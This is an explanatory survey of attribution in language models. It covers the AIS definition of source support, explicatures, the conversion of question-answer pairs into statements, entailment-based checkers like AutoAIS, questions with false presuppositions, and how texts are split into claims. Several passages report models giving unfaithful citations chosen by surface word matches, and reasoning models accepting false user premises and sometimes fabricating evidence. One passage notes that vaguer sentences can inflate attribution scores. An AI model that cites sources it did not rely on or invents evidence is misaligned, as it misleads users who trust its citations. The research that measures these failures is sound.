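# Attributing Statements and Attributing Answers in Language Models

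## What does it mean for a source to support a statement?

In research on language models, attribution means tying a statement that a model has written to a source that supports it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI search, write fluent text on nearly any subject, and some of that text is wrong or unsupported. A source lets the reader check it. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) sets out perhaps the simplest version of the task, where a system returns a short answer and one passage that supports it. Most of what models write is longer and consists of declarative sentences that each tell the reader something about the world. On the propositional view, these statements are what a source supports or fails to support.

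That view needs a definition of support, and much later work uses the one in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), a Google Research paper that calls it Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. The paper's running example is a short conversation. A user asks a chatbot what George Harrison's first solo album was and learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the chatbot replies, "he was 25 years old."

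No source could support the reply "he was 25 years old" without its context, because every man who lives long enough is 25 at some point. The reply makes a checkable claim only because of the two questions and one answer that came before it.

### Sentences that stand alone

Rashkin and colleagues start with the easy case, a sentence that needs no help from a conversation. They define a standalone proposition as a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time of speaking is known. Four sentences show where the line falls:

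- "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" qualifies.
- "He was 25 years old" doesn't, because the reader can't tell who "he" is.
- "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't either, which is less obvious. The name is there, but the occasion is missing.
- "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, because the time of speaking fills the gap. Harrison died in November 2001, so the sentence is false in 2010 and true in 2021, and in either year its meaning is clear.

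For sentences like these, a set of passages *P* supports a sentence *s* at time *t* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The system points to these passages, which can come from any fixed collection, such as a set of web pages or a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between things).

Suppose the system cites a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's dates as 25 February 1943 to 29 November 2001 and the release date of *Wonderwall Music*, his debut solo album, as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't include his age at the release. A checker that only matched numbers would reach the right verdict by accident, because the only 25 in the paragraph is the day of his birth. The hearer has to subtract 1943 from 1968 to get 25 and recognize that his February birthday had already passed by November. The exact day of release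 isn't needed. If the paragraph gave only "February 1968" as the release date, Harrison could have been 24 or 25, and the paragraph would not support the statement.

So a passage supports both what it states outright and what follows from it with a bit of reasoning. Under the definition, a system can also cite several passages that support a statement only when combined.

### What a sentence means in its context

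Most sentences in a conversation, such as "he was 25 years old", don't stand alone, so we need a way to turn them into claims that a passage can support. Rashkin and colleagues use the explicature, a paraphrase that states what a sentence means in its context without relying on the surrounding text. The full context of a sentence is the time plus everything the user and system have written before it, with a record of who wrote what. The bare context is the time alone. An explicature is any sentence that a reader can interpret in the bare context and that is true there under the same conditions as the original is in the full context. A sentence may have several explicatures, but they all mean the same thing, so we can speak of *the* explicature.

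The explicature of the chatbot's reply is that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The explicature would be the same if the system had replied only "25 years old", which is why a bare answer to a question can count as a statement.

Some replies have no explicature. If the system had answered "the band was The Beatles" or "it was 25", a reader could not tell what it was claiming. Rashkin and colleagues write NULL instead of a paraphrase for such replies. No source can support them, even if the source contains every word of the reply.

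The idea of explicature comes from relevance theory, an approach within pragmatics, the study of how context shapes meaning. Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, build on the philosopher Paul Grice's claim that a speaker gives evidence of what she means and the hearer infers it. In an older model, the hearer simply decodes it. On the traditional view, hearers need inference for explicit content only to work out who "he" is and which sense of an ambiguous word applies. Anything else they infer is implicature, which the speaker conveys without stating. Robyn Carston, whose 1988 chapter AIS cites, and other relevance theorists held that explicit content takes more inference than that. Literariness' *relevance theory* (2020) reproduces Sperber and Wilson's definition of an explicature as an inferential development of the logical form that an utterance encodes. Bach, in *Impliciture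 vs. explicature*, places explicature between what a speaker strictly says and implicature.

The Harrison reply shows why AIS needs the wider notion. Replacing "he" with its referent gives only "George Harrison was 25 years old", which still isn't a standalone proposition because the reader has to supply the whole clause about the album. If the user also infers that 25 is young for a solo record, that is an implicature, and the definition doesn't require the source to support it.

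Linguists disagree about whether hearers form explicatures. *Rethinking explicit utterance content* argues that none of the usual reasons is enough to show that they do. AIS doesn't depend on the answer to this question about mental processing, because it requires only that a suitable paraphrase exists and that people can judge it.

"Proposition" has a slightly different meaning in philosophy than in AIS. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stipulates that propositions are the things different people can believe or doubt in common, and the primary things that are true or false. If Harrison had told an interviewer "I was 25" when asked about the album, he would have expressed the same proposition as the chatbot in different words. A standalone proposition in AIS is a sentence, so it expresses a proposition in the philosophical sense rather than being one. The difference rarely matters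 in practice, but it explains why a source can support a statement without sharing its wording.

With the explicature in place, the full definition has four conditions. A sentence in its context is attributable to identified sources if:

1. the system provides a set of passages along with the sentence;
2. the sentence is interpretable in its context, so that it has an explicature;
3. the explicature is a standalone proposition;
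4. a generic hearer would affirm "According to these passages, [explicature]", taken at the relevant time.

The chatbot's reply meets all four conditions if the system shows the Wikipedia paragraph with it. If the system shows no source, the reply fails the first condition and does not qualify as AIS, even if it is true and the user could easily have found the paragraph.

### The generic hearer

There is no generic hearer. Rashkin and colleagues say that real judges differ in background and expertise, and even their own example depends on shared knowledge. The Wikipedia paragraph calls *Wonderwall Music* "his" debut album. To read "his" as Harrison's, the hearer relies on knowing that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums, and few people would object to that.

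Another of their examples is harder to judge. A source gives the running times of the theatrical editions of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know from elsewhere that these three films make up the trilogy, and has to assume that the statement is about the theatrical editions. Raters are instructed to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text, but they always rely on some background knowledge. The definition doesn't limit how much they can use, and the phrase "a chosen level of confidence" leaves that decision to whoever applies it.

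The definition also idealises the setting by assuming that the user and system communicate by text and share no context except the time. If a chatbot remembers last week's conversation or can see the user's screen, the explicature would have to account for that context.

AIS does not apply to some sentences. If the chatbot adds "Have you heard that album?", the sentence has a clear explicature, but it fails the third condition because that explicature is a question. Commands and requests fail for the same reason. AIS therefore misses claims that a question presupposes without stating. For example, asking why Harrison waited until 1975 to make a solo album falsely presupposes that he hadn't made one earlier. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that one might evaluate such presuppositions, but they leave this to future work. They also leave open how to treat systems that mix information with chit-chat.

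### A supported statement can be false

Support is a relation between a statement and a source, so a source that contains a mistake can support a false statement. If a misprint in the Wikipedia paragraph had changed 1968 to 1986, the paragraph would support the false statement that Harrison was 43 when the album came out, and would no longer support the true statement that he was 25.

Attribution is deliberately separate from truth. Bohnet and colleagues point out that judging whether a claim is true is hard for all but the simplest questions. Attribution avoids the need for that judgment because readers can see the source and decide how far to trust it. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) likewise avoid the term "fact-checking" for their work in *RARR*, because a claim can be attributed to a source that is wrong. The AIS instructions tell raters to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy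 and leave source quality to a separate task.

A citation to a bad page is worth little even if the page supports the statement, which is a reason to measure source quality as well as support. Combining the two into one score would hide which of them had failed. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, likewise treats attribution and factual correctness as separate dimensions and recommends always measuring correctness too.

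### Supporting a statement is different from causing it

"Attribution" has two senses in machine learning, which *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) names separately. A corroborative attribution, the sense used here, identifies a source that supports the output. A contributive attribution identifies training data that strongly influenced the model to produce it. A web page that the model never saw in training can corroborate a statement, and methods that trace influence sometimes flag training documents whose content is unrelated to the output.

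Their framework covers both by scoring how well a source fits a piece of output and counting the source as an attribution if the score is above a cutoff. The "according to" test is one way of scoring, and other ways give other kinds of attribution. The piece of output can be any stretch of words, such as "3,475 kilometers" in reply to a question about the Moon's diameter.

AIS concerns only whether a source corroborates a statement, but many readers will take a citation to mean that the model got its information from that source, especially when the system retrieves documents and gives them to the model before it writes its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) therefore calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model asked for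 the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" from memory and then look for a document to cite. If it picks one that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but not faithful, and readers can't tell from the text that the model didn't rely on the document.

To see how often this happens, they took short phrases from the cited answers of Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for this kind of task, pasted them into other documents, and ran the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases where it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% of cases where it was chosen at random.

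*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared each result with a run that had no pasted phrase. When the phrase was added to a relevant but uncited passage, the model cited that passage in 9 to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model had cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker, but it switched to the plot summary of a Batman television episode once that summary ended with the words "Heath Ledger plays the". When the phrase was added to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage somewhere in 79 to 90% of cases, compared with 100% without the phrase, so these high rates don't show that the phrase attracted citations. This problem doesn't explain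 the drop from 57%, because the model never cited the relevant but uncited passages in the comparison runs. The two studies used different models and scored the results differently.

Neither study directly observes a citation that is correct but unfaithful. A plot summary with "Heath Ledger plays the" added to the end doesn't support the statement about the Joker, so the new citation also fails the "according to" test. The experiments show that a few matching words can move a citation, and the researchers infer from this that the original citation may have rested on matching words too. Khan and Bhuyan also offer a more charitable explanation, which they haven't ruled out. Their prompt instructed the model to answer from the passages, and the added words were in the passage, so the model was arguably following instructions.

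Evidence from inside a model also supports the inference. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same questions with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then swapped internal activations between the two runs to find which parts of the network drive the decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. The study covers one small model answering single-fact questions with very short documents, which is too narrow a basis for generalising, but it is a good reason not to read a citation as a record of how the model arrived at its answer. Users can still open the cited page to check whether it supports the claim.

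### The 2021 rating study

Rashkin and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people could apply their definition. They hired nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, native speakers of Indian English with no background in linguistics, and trained them in stages. Five annotators judged each example, and the majority decided.

Annotators first see the system's output and any earlier turns of the conversation, but not the source, and judge whether all of the information in the output is interpretable. If they answer "yes", they then see the source and judge whether it fully supports all of that information. Hiding the source in the first step turned out to be crucial because people are used to cooperating with whoever is talking to them. Annotators who can see the source will unknowingly use it to make sense of a vague sentence.

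The instructions for judging support use a test from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR: would the source agree with this interpretation? Even a small addition can fail this test. For example, a page that dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904 doesn't support "late 1904". Misleading wording and missing context also count against an output. This is arguably stricter than the formal definition, since a misleading sentence can have a true explicature. Annotators gave one verdict for the whole output, so a single unsupported detail was enough to make it fail.

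The study covered four datasets, with 200 examples for each model:

| Dataset | Task | Model outputs judged interpretable | Of those, supported | Interpretable human references that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | answering questions in a conversation | 43–99% | 22–88% | 88% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | chatting with the help of Wikipedia | 84–100% | 20–92% | 16% |
| CNN/DailyMail | summarising news articles | 90% | 87–99% | 54% |
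| ToTTo | describing part of a table | 79–91% | 85–89% | 91% |

The percentages come from models of 2021 and earlier, so they are useful mainly as a check on the method, and they look sensible. On QReCC, models that were not given the source document scored 22 to 25% for support, against 87 to 88% for fine-tuned models that were. Among the news summarisers, the one that copied sentences from the article scored highest and the one that wrote its own scored lowest.

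The human references in the table scored surprisingly low. In Wizard of Wikipedia, people wrote replies to be engaging as well as informative, and they freely added things about themselves, such as having parents from Kentucky. The news summaries came from journalists' highlights, which sometimes contained facts missing from the article. One mentioned that the football club Blackpool was bottom of its league, presumably because sports readers would know. Good human writing can therefore fail AIS, and a model trained on it will learn to write unsupported statements.

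Annotators agreed fairly well on support. Pairs gave the same verdict 88 to 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. Agreement on interpretability varied more, with an alpha of 0.91 on QReCC but only 0.46 on the news summaries. Two of the researchers then rated 50 examples from each of these two datasets. The annotators agreed with them moderately well on support (0.61 for news summaries and 0.54 for QReCC), but no better than chance on whether the summaries were interpretable (−0.04).

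Much of the disagreement on support in QReCC was about names. The annotators accepted a document about "mayer" as support for a statement about John Mayer, but the researchers did not. The annotators themselves split on a similar case, where three of the five found that a document mentioning only "veneman" did not support a statement about Ann Veneman. The generic hearer does cause trouble, then, but in this study mainly where the text itself was vague.

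### Entailment models and AutoAIS

Human rating is slow. Even practised annotators took over a minute to rate a conversational reply and more than four minutes to rate a news summary. The usual substitute is an entailment model, a classifier that estimates how likely it is that one text (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis). *TRUE* (2022), by Honovich and colleagues, compared automatic checks for factual consistency on 11 datasets and found large entailment models among the strongest.

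Gao and colleagues used the classifier from that work to build an automatic version of the AIS rating, AutoAIS. They first rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense outside its text, which does the job of the explicature. The classifier then scores the sentence against every snippet of evidence, and the best score counts. For a text *y* with a set of evidence *A*:

AutoAIS(*y*, *A*) = average over sentences *s* in *y* of [ maximum over snippets *e* in *A* of NLI(*e*, *s*) ]

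Here NLI(*e*, *s*) is the model's probability that snippet *e* entails sentence *s*. Only the highest-scoring snippet counts, so a sentence that needs two snippets combined to support it will tend to score low.

Bohnet and colleagues compared AutoAIS with human raters, who answered the same two questions as in the 2021 study. Their classifier, a version of Google's T5 model with 11 billion parameters, gives a score between 0 and 1, and they counted 0.5 or more as supported. The automatic and human scores for whole systems had a correlation of 0.96, but the correlation on single questions was much lower and varied from system to system. When they used AutoAIS to choose which passage a system should cite, human raters scored the results lower than the overall trend predicted. AutoAIS can therefore rank systems, but it is much less reliable for judging a single sentence.

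## Is attributing an answer the same as attributing a statement?

Bohnet and colleagues tested their systems only on short answers, although their eventual goal is a language model that can support whatever it states about the world. They defend this choice by calling statements and answers to questions "essentially equivalent". In their example, a user asks "when did the first dinosaurs live" and the system answers "230 million years ago". Together, the question and answer mean the same as the sentence "the first dinosaurs lived 230 million years ago", so a passage that supports the answer should also support the sentence.

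Their task has a simple form. There is a fixed collection *C* of units, such as every paragraph in Wikipedia. The input is a question *x*, and the system *g* returns a pair:

*g*(*x*) = (*a*, *c*)

Here *a* is the answer, a text string, and *c* points to one unit in *C*. Raters apply the AIS test to the answer in the context of the question, and a system's score is the share of its answers that most raters judge to pass. Many questions have more than one good pair of *a* and *c*. For "where did the tea come from in the boston tea party", the reference answers were England and the East India Company. One system answered "China", which is also a fair answer, and cited a Wikipedia paragraph about the Company's right to sell Chinese tea in the colonies.

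Bohnet and colleagues expected some difficulties in moving from attributing answers to attributing full texts. Someone has to decide which statements need a source, some statements need several sources, and most statements aren't answers to questions. Their working hypothesis was that progress on attributing answers would still carry over to full texts, but their experiments didn't test this because they used only short-answer questions.

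### Turning a question and an answer into a sentence

Most people who study the meaning of questions would side with Bohnet and colleagues here. Most theorists require an answer to be something true or false. For the question "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry, this makes "Jimmy Carter was the President of the USA in 1978" an answer, but not the bare name "Jimmy Carter". The logician Pavel Tichý held that the answer is the name, not the sentence. If he were right, it would make little sense to ask whether a source supports an answer, because a name can't be true or false.

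AIS follows the majority approach. When a reply is a fragment, such as "25 years old" in the Harrison conversation, the source has to support its explicature, the full statement it expresses in context, rather than the fragment alone. Rashkin and colleagues call such replies important and frequent.

A program can build such sentences automatically. In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) converted large existing collections of questions and answers into training data for entailment models. Their method combines "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz" into "Liz called Taylor", and uses the passage that came with the question as the premise.

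Demszky and colleagues' first converter used grammatical rules. Given "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" and "Trader Joe's", it has to attach "where" to "go" rather than "buy", and add "to" before the shop's name. This is hard to write down as rules, so they also trained a neural network on about 100,000 examples from crowd workers. The workers wrote the sentences without seeing the passage so that they couldn't add facts from it.

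The rule-based converter reproduced a human-written sentence exactly in 30 to 54% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the neural one in 44 to 57%. These figures understate how good the output was, because most question-answer pairs have more than one acceptable sentence. Some errors were harmless, such as "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958", but others changed the claim. Given a question about when Johnson crashed into the wall, the neural converter wrote "Johnson shot into the wall halfway through the race".

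Later converters also had trouble with long questions. The one in *Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (2022) often left the answer out of the statement when the question was long or had complex syntax. As a crude fix, a script added the answer to the end of any statement that contained fewer than half of the answer's words.

Yes/no questions are different because the question already contains the whole claim and the answer only affirms or denies it. In practice, people rarely stop at "yes" or "no". Mo, Fetahu and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Decontextualization of Yes/No Question and Answers into Factual Statements*, show the variety with the question "Did Sandy want coffee?":

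- "Yes" gives the statement that Sandy wanted coffee.
- "No, Sandy wants tea" gives two statements, a denial and an alternative.
- "Yes, Sandy wants coffee, only if there is cake too" gives a conditional statement. A converter that drops the condition produces a stronger claim than the speaker made.
- "She'd rather have water" contains neither "yes" nor "no", and the reader has to infer the denial.

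Mo and colleagues collected 1,500 examples from product questions on Amazon, and the annotators' work shows how much a rewrite can involve. To rewrite the answer to a customer who asked whether a monitor had a camera, the annotators had to recover the "no", restate the denial in full, replace "this monitor" with the product's name, and turn the answerer's remark about connecting a game console into a statement about what "you" can do.

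Even a correct conversion can make a test easier. For *CoverBench*, a test of how well models verify complex claims, Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024) converted questions and answers into statements, partly by hand and partly with a prompted language model, and checked every generated statement by hand. One dataset became easier when converted, and they dropped it. In another, made of biomedical yes/no questions, statements containing a negation tended to be unsupported, so a model could do well by looking for "not" without reading the source. They countered this by selecting examples that models got wrong when shown only the claim.

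### Using the sentence to check the answer

Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, used conversion to catch bad answers. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A question-answering model picks an answer out of a passage.
2. A converter, trained on the sentences from Demszky and colleagues, turns the question and answer into a statement.
3. Another model rewrites the sentence that contained the answer so that it makes sense without the rest of the passage.
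4. An entailment model judges whether the rewritten sentence supports the statement.

The entailment model was tested on a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Without having seen any data from it, the model rejected 78.5% of the answers proposed for the unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to the others. That is a good result for 2021, but it still means the model rejected more than one in six correct answers. In one of the correct rejections, the question asked which naval base fell to the Normans, and the question-answering model proposed Dyrrachium. The entailment model rejected this answer because the passage described Dyrrachium as a naval base that fell to the Byzantines.

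The checker worked best when combined with the question-answering model's own confidence. Chen and colleagues fed both probabilities into a simple classifier and had the system answer only the fifth of questions with the highest combined confidence. F1, which measures word overlap between the system's answer and the reference, rose from 81.6 to 87.1. Entailment models trained only on ordinary entailment data were poor checkers on their own.

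Chen and colleagues examined 300 of the checker's errors and traced only 7 to the question converter. In one of these, the question was how old the vice president of the United States is, and the model answered "Mike Pence". The converter produced "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", a fluent sentence that was true at the time and that a source could easily support, even though it doesn't answer the question.

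### The description inside the question

Chen and colleagues' main example is a question about the television series *The Good Place*: "Who plays the bad guy in the Good Place?" The system correctly answers "Ted Danson". According to the passage, Danson plays Michael, who introduces a woman in the afterlife to a heaven-like utopia he designed. The passage doesn't identify Michael as the bad guy. The entailment model rejects the converted statement, "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place", which includes that description.

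So the source has to support both the words the system wrote and whatever the answer took over from the question. Formally this is no objection to Bohnet and colleagues, because the explicature of "Ted Danson" already includes the description "the bad guy". In practice, a rater who sees a question, an answer and a passage that mentions Ted Danson may well accept the answer without checking that description, because it came from the user and the system supplied only the name.

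The error analysis suggests that this is common in question-answering data. Among 100 errors on each dataset, Chen and colleagues found 23 on Natural Questions and 42 on TriviaQA in which the answer was right but the passage didn't cover the rest of the question. In one, the dataset lists John von Neumann as the developer of the central processing unit, but the passage mentions only a paper he circulated in 1945 about a computer called EDVAC. Chen and colleagues found only 2 such errors on the dataset whose question writers had worked from the passage itself. They argue that a checker should reject these answers, and for attribution that seems clearly correct, because someone who opens the source to learn whether Michael is a villain won't find out.

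### Questions that assume something false

Sometimes the description in the question is wrong. Belnap and Steel, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, say that a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when the statement is true. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the USA had exactly one President in 1978.

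Consider "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?", a question from the title of a 2021 paper by Najoung Kim and colleagues. Suppose the system answers "Thomas Edison" and cites a page that credits Edison with the invention. There are two ways to convert this:

- "Thomas Edison invented the lightbulb." The page supports this, but the false part of the question has disappeared.
- "The linguist Thomas Edison invented the lightbulb." The page doesn't support this, and the answer fails.

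Both versions are natural English. Demszky and colleagues found that "which" questions were the hardest to convert, most likely because the converter has to decide which words of the question phrase to keep. Here, that choice determines whether the answer counts as attributed. The explicature should keep the word "linguist", since a user who reads "Thomas Edison" in reply to this question will conclude that Edison was a linguist.

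A better reply is that no linguist invented the lightbulb. Most theorists call this a corrective answer and don't count it as a direct answer to the question. *CREPE* (2022), a dataset of questions with false presuppositions, takes the more practical view that a system can answer such a question by identifying and correcting the false presupposition. The correction is itself a statement and needs its own source, which may be hard to find because pages about Edison rarely mention that he was not a linguist.

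False presuppositions are common enough to matter. *CREPE* found them in 25% of questions on online forums. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found them in about 13% of a sample of 100 questions that people had asked chatbots. With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be from 8 to 21%, and it may be higher in fields such as medicine and law, where users know less.

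Models often go along with false presuppositions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, built questions around some 13,000 claims, worded from neutral to insistent. Reasoning models available in December 2025 failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims, and reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11%. The failure rate was 37 to 70% at the most insistent level, where the user demands a piece of writing with citations. The researchers read 240 of the failures and found outright fabricated evidence in around 12% of them, almost all in response to requests for evidence-based writing.

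One remedy is to extract each presupposition and check it, but Wang and colleagues found that methods that catch more false presuppositions also reject more true ones. One method they tested begins by rewriting the question as a statement. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash web search and a list of presuppositions from questions about cancer, it correctly rejected 96 of the 100 false ones but accepted only 36 of the 116 true ones. It did better on simpler facts about named people and things, accepting 76% of the true ones.

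To estimate the effect on ordinary use, Wang and colleagues scored replies from 1 to 5 and weighted the scores by how often each kind of question occurs:

overall score = 0.13 × (score on questions with false presuppositions) + 0.87 × (score on the rest)

By this measure, simply answering the question beat every method for catching false presuppositions. Wang and colleagues blame checkers that treat a presupposition as false when they can't verify it. Attribution can avoid this mistake, because finding no source for a claim is different from finding that the claim is false. A system could say that it found no evidence that Edison was a linguist without correcting the user.

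### Answers that claim to be complete

Bohnet and colleagues introduce their task with the question "what is the order of the netflix marvel shows?" The answer is a list: *Daredevil*, *Jessica Jones*, *Luke Cage*, *Iron Fist*, *The Defenders*, *The Punisher*. The cited Wikipedia paragraph names all six with their years, so the case seems easy at first.

The converted statement would be something like "The Netflix Marvel shows, in order, are *Daredevil*, *Jessica Jones*…", which claims that there are no other shows and that the order is right. Searching for the six titles would not check either claim. The years don't settle the order, because *Daredevil* and *Jessica Jones* both began in 2015 and the last three shows in the list all began in 2017. The paragraph describes the first four series as culminating in *The Defenders*, which places it after them, but the reader has to infer the place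 of *The Punisher* from the order in which the paragraph mentions it. The paragraph refers to "several" series and then describes these six, so most readers would assume that the list is complete, but a strict rater could object that the paragraph never states this.

Theories of questions differ on how much such an answer claims. Suppose someone asks who is coming to dinner, and only Paul and Nina are coming. On Charles Hamblin's theory, the possible answers include "Paul is coming". Groenendijk and Stokhof hold that a question asks for the true exhaustive answer, which here is "Only Paul and Nina are coming". *Short answers as tests* (Zhang 2023) reaches a similar result for fragment answers. On this account, "who smiled" picks out everyone who smiled, and the reply "Mary and Max" is a test of whether that group is Mary and Max.

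The difference matters for attribution. A guest list with Paul's name on it supports "Paul is coming", but to support "only Paul and Nina are coming", the source also has to rule out everyone else. A user who asks for a list of television shows surely wants the exhaustive reading, so the converter should write that the shows "are" these six. If it writes that the shows "include" these six, the statement is much easier to support but no longer answers the question.

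An answer with a single item can involve the same sort of claim. For "when was the last time clemson won the national championship", a system answered "2018" and cited a paragraph that mentions wins in 2016 and 2018. The word "last" rules out any later win, so the paragraph supports the answer only if the reader trusts the paragraph to be complete and up to date. The dataset's reference answer, 2016, had become outdated because of the later win.

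### Answers to "why"

A "why" question usually has a longer answer, and the converted statement links two facts with "because". The source has to support the link as well as the facts, but there can be little evidence for the link. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the question asks for the results of the development of Florida's railroads, and the answer is that "towns grew and farmland was cultivated". The source states that Henry Flagler built a railroad along the east coast and, after a semicolon, that towns grew and farmland was cultivated along the line.

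The entailment model rejected the statement, and Chen and colleagues count that as a mistake. Most readers would probably agree, because the growth followed the railroad in time and place. Still, the passage contains no word for cause. If someone asks "Why did towns grow along Florida's east coast?", the answer "because Flagler built a railroad" sounds like the main explanation. The passage supports that even less, since it doesn't discuss any other reasons people might have moved there.

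Hempel and Oppenheim suggested in 1948 that explaining something scientifically amounts to answering a "why" question. One example is the question of why planets follow elliptical orbits. A page might give the shape of the orbits in one paragraph and the law of gravity in another. Whether that page supports the answer that the orbits are elliptical because of gravity depends on how much physics the generic hearer knows.

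### Statements without a question

All of these cases included a question to consult. Most sentences in a long text don't have one, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone which question it answers. "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place" could answer who plays the villain, which part Danson has, or which series he appears in. The truth conditions are the same each time, so the same passages support the sentence under the "according to" test, but the part the reader most needs to check changes with the question.

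Wallat and colleagues give an example of misplaced citations. A user asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer states that in the novel *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months. It cites two documents for the word "novel" and three for the title, but none for "three months". The title was already in the question, so citing a source for it adds almost nothing, yet those citations would still count toward a score averaged over all citations. We can see the problem because we know the question. If the same sentence appeared in an essay, it would be much harder to tell which part most needed a source.

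Questions also help to recover what a cited word means. In another of their examples, a user asks for the biggest penguin in the world, and the system replies that the emperor penguin is the "tallest" or biggest, with a citation only on the word "tallest". A source can't support a single word, so a checker has to use the rest of the sentence to reconstruct the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Asking whether the cited document contains the word "tallest" would be a different and much easier test.

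The question also sets how much detail the answer needs. The philosopher David Braun would count "Someone over three inches tall was the President of the USA in 1978" as a correct answer to the question about Jimmy Carter. Nearly any source about Carter's presidency supports it, given a little common sense, and it is useless. Inquisitive semantics, a theory that counts a response as an answer if it resolves the issue that the question raises, makes the underlying problem precise. Let *Q* be the set of statements that resolve a question. Then:

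- if *p* is in *Q* and *q* entails *p*, then *q* is also in *Q*;
- if a source supports *q* and *q* entails *p*, then the source also supports *p*.

An answer that resolves the question still does so when a system adds detail, though the source may no longer support it. Removing detail never makes a supported answer unsupported, but the answer may then fail to resolve the question. Attributed question answering therefore discourages both vagueness and unsupported detail, provided that someone also judges whether the answer is any good. Without a question, a statement only needs support, so a system can raise its attribution score by writing vaguer sentences.

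### Checking a statement by asking questions

If the problem is that a statement comes without a question, a checker can generate questions from the statement, answer them from the source, and compare the answers with the statement. Rashkin and colleagues mention several earlier methods of this kind for finding unsupported content in summaries.

Turning a statement into a question can leave part of the statement unchecked. A checker might turn "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*" into "Who plays the bad guy?", find Ted Danson in the passage and accept the statement. The question-answering model in Chen and colleagues' pipeline gave that answer. The checker would also have to check whether the character is a bad guy. It could use the question "Does Ted Danson play the bad guy in *The Good Place*?" instead, but answering that is as hard as judging the original statement.

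Questions are more useful for claims with several parts. For *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022), annotators broke 1,200 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact into yes/no questions. They could read the fact-checkers' reasoning, so they could ask about what a claim implied as well as what it stated. One Facebook post claimed that Nancy Pelosi had bought $1.25 million of Tesla stock the day before Joe Biden ordered all federal vehicles to be electric. Two of the questions follow from the wording: did she buy the stock on that day, and does the order cover all federal vehicles? A third is whether the purchase was improper insider trading, which the post never alleges but is obviously meant to suggest.

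The "according to" test doesn't cover that third question, because the accusation of insider trading is an implicature and not part of the explicature. A source that confirmed the purchase, the date and the order would support the statement but not the accusation. AIS raters should mark down such misleading wording, but they can only do so if they notice it.

A T5 model with 3 billion parameters, trained on these examples, recovered 74% of the annotators' literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. With the fact-checkers' explanation added to its input, the figures rose to 95% and 50%. A current model would surely do better, but it wouldn't close the gap entirely. Some implied questions occur only to someone who already knows the background, and a checker that has to find its sources by asking questions may not know it yet.

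## How should a text be divided into statements?

In the 2021 AIS study, one unsupported detail was enough to fail a whole reply. A checker that divides the reply into smaller statements, or subclaims, can credit those that a source supports and identify those that the source doesn't support. Researchers call this step decomposition and often call the resulting statements "atomic facts", although they haven't agreed on a natural smallest unit for dividing a text.

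### Four ways to divide one sentence

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compared methods of dividing text into statements, using biographies written by language models. In one biography, GPT-4 wrote that Alfred Hitchcock died on April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air, California, and left behind a rich legacy of suspenseful and thrilling films that still captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers.

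The simplest choice is to treat the whole sentence as one statement. A source that gives a different day for the death then doesn't support the statement, even if it confirms the rest.

A text can also be divided clause by clause. Worledge and colleagues define a clause-level standalone proposition as a standalone proposition that doesn't break down into two or more non-overlapping ones. Their example, that in 2010 Barack Obama was president of the United States and a father of two, breaks into one statement about his office and one about his children. "In 2010, Barack Obama was a father" also follows, but it repeats part of "a father of two", so it gives no reason to divide further.

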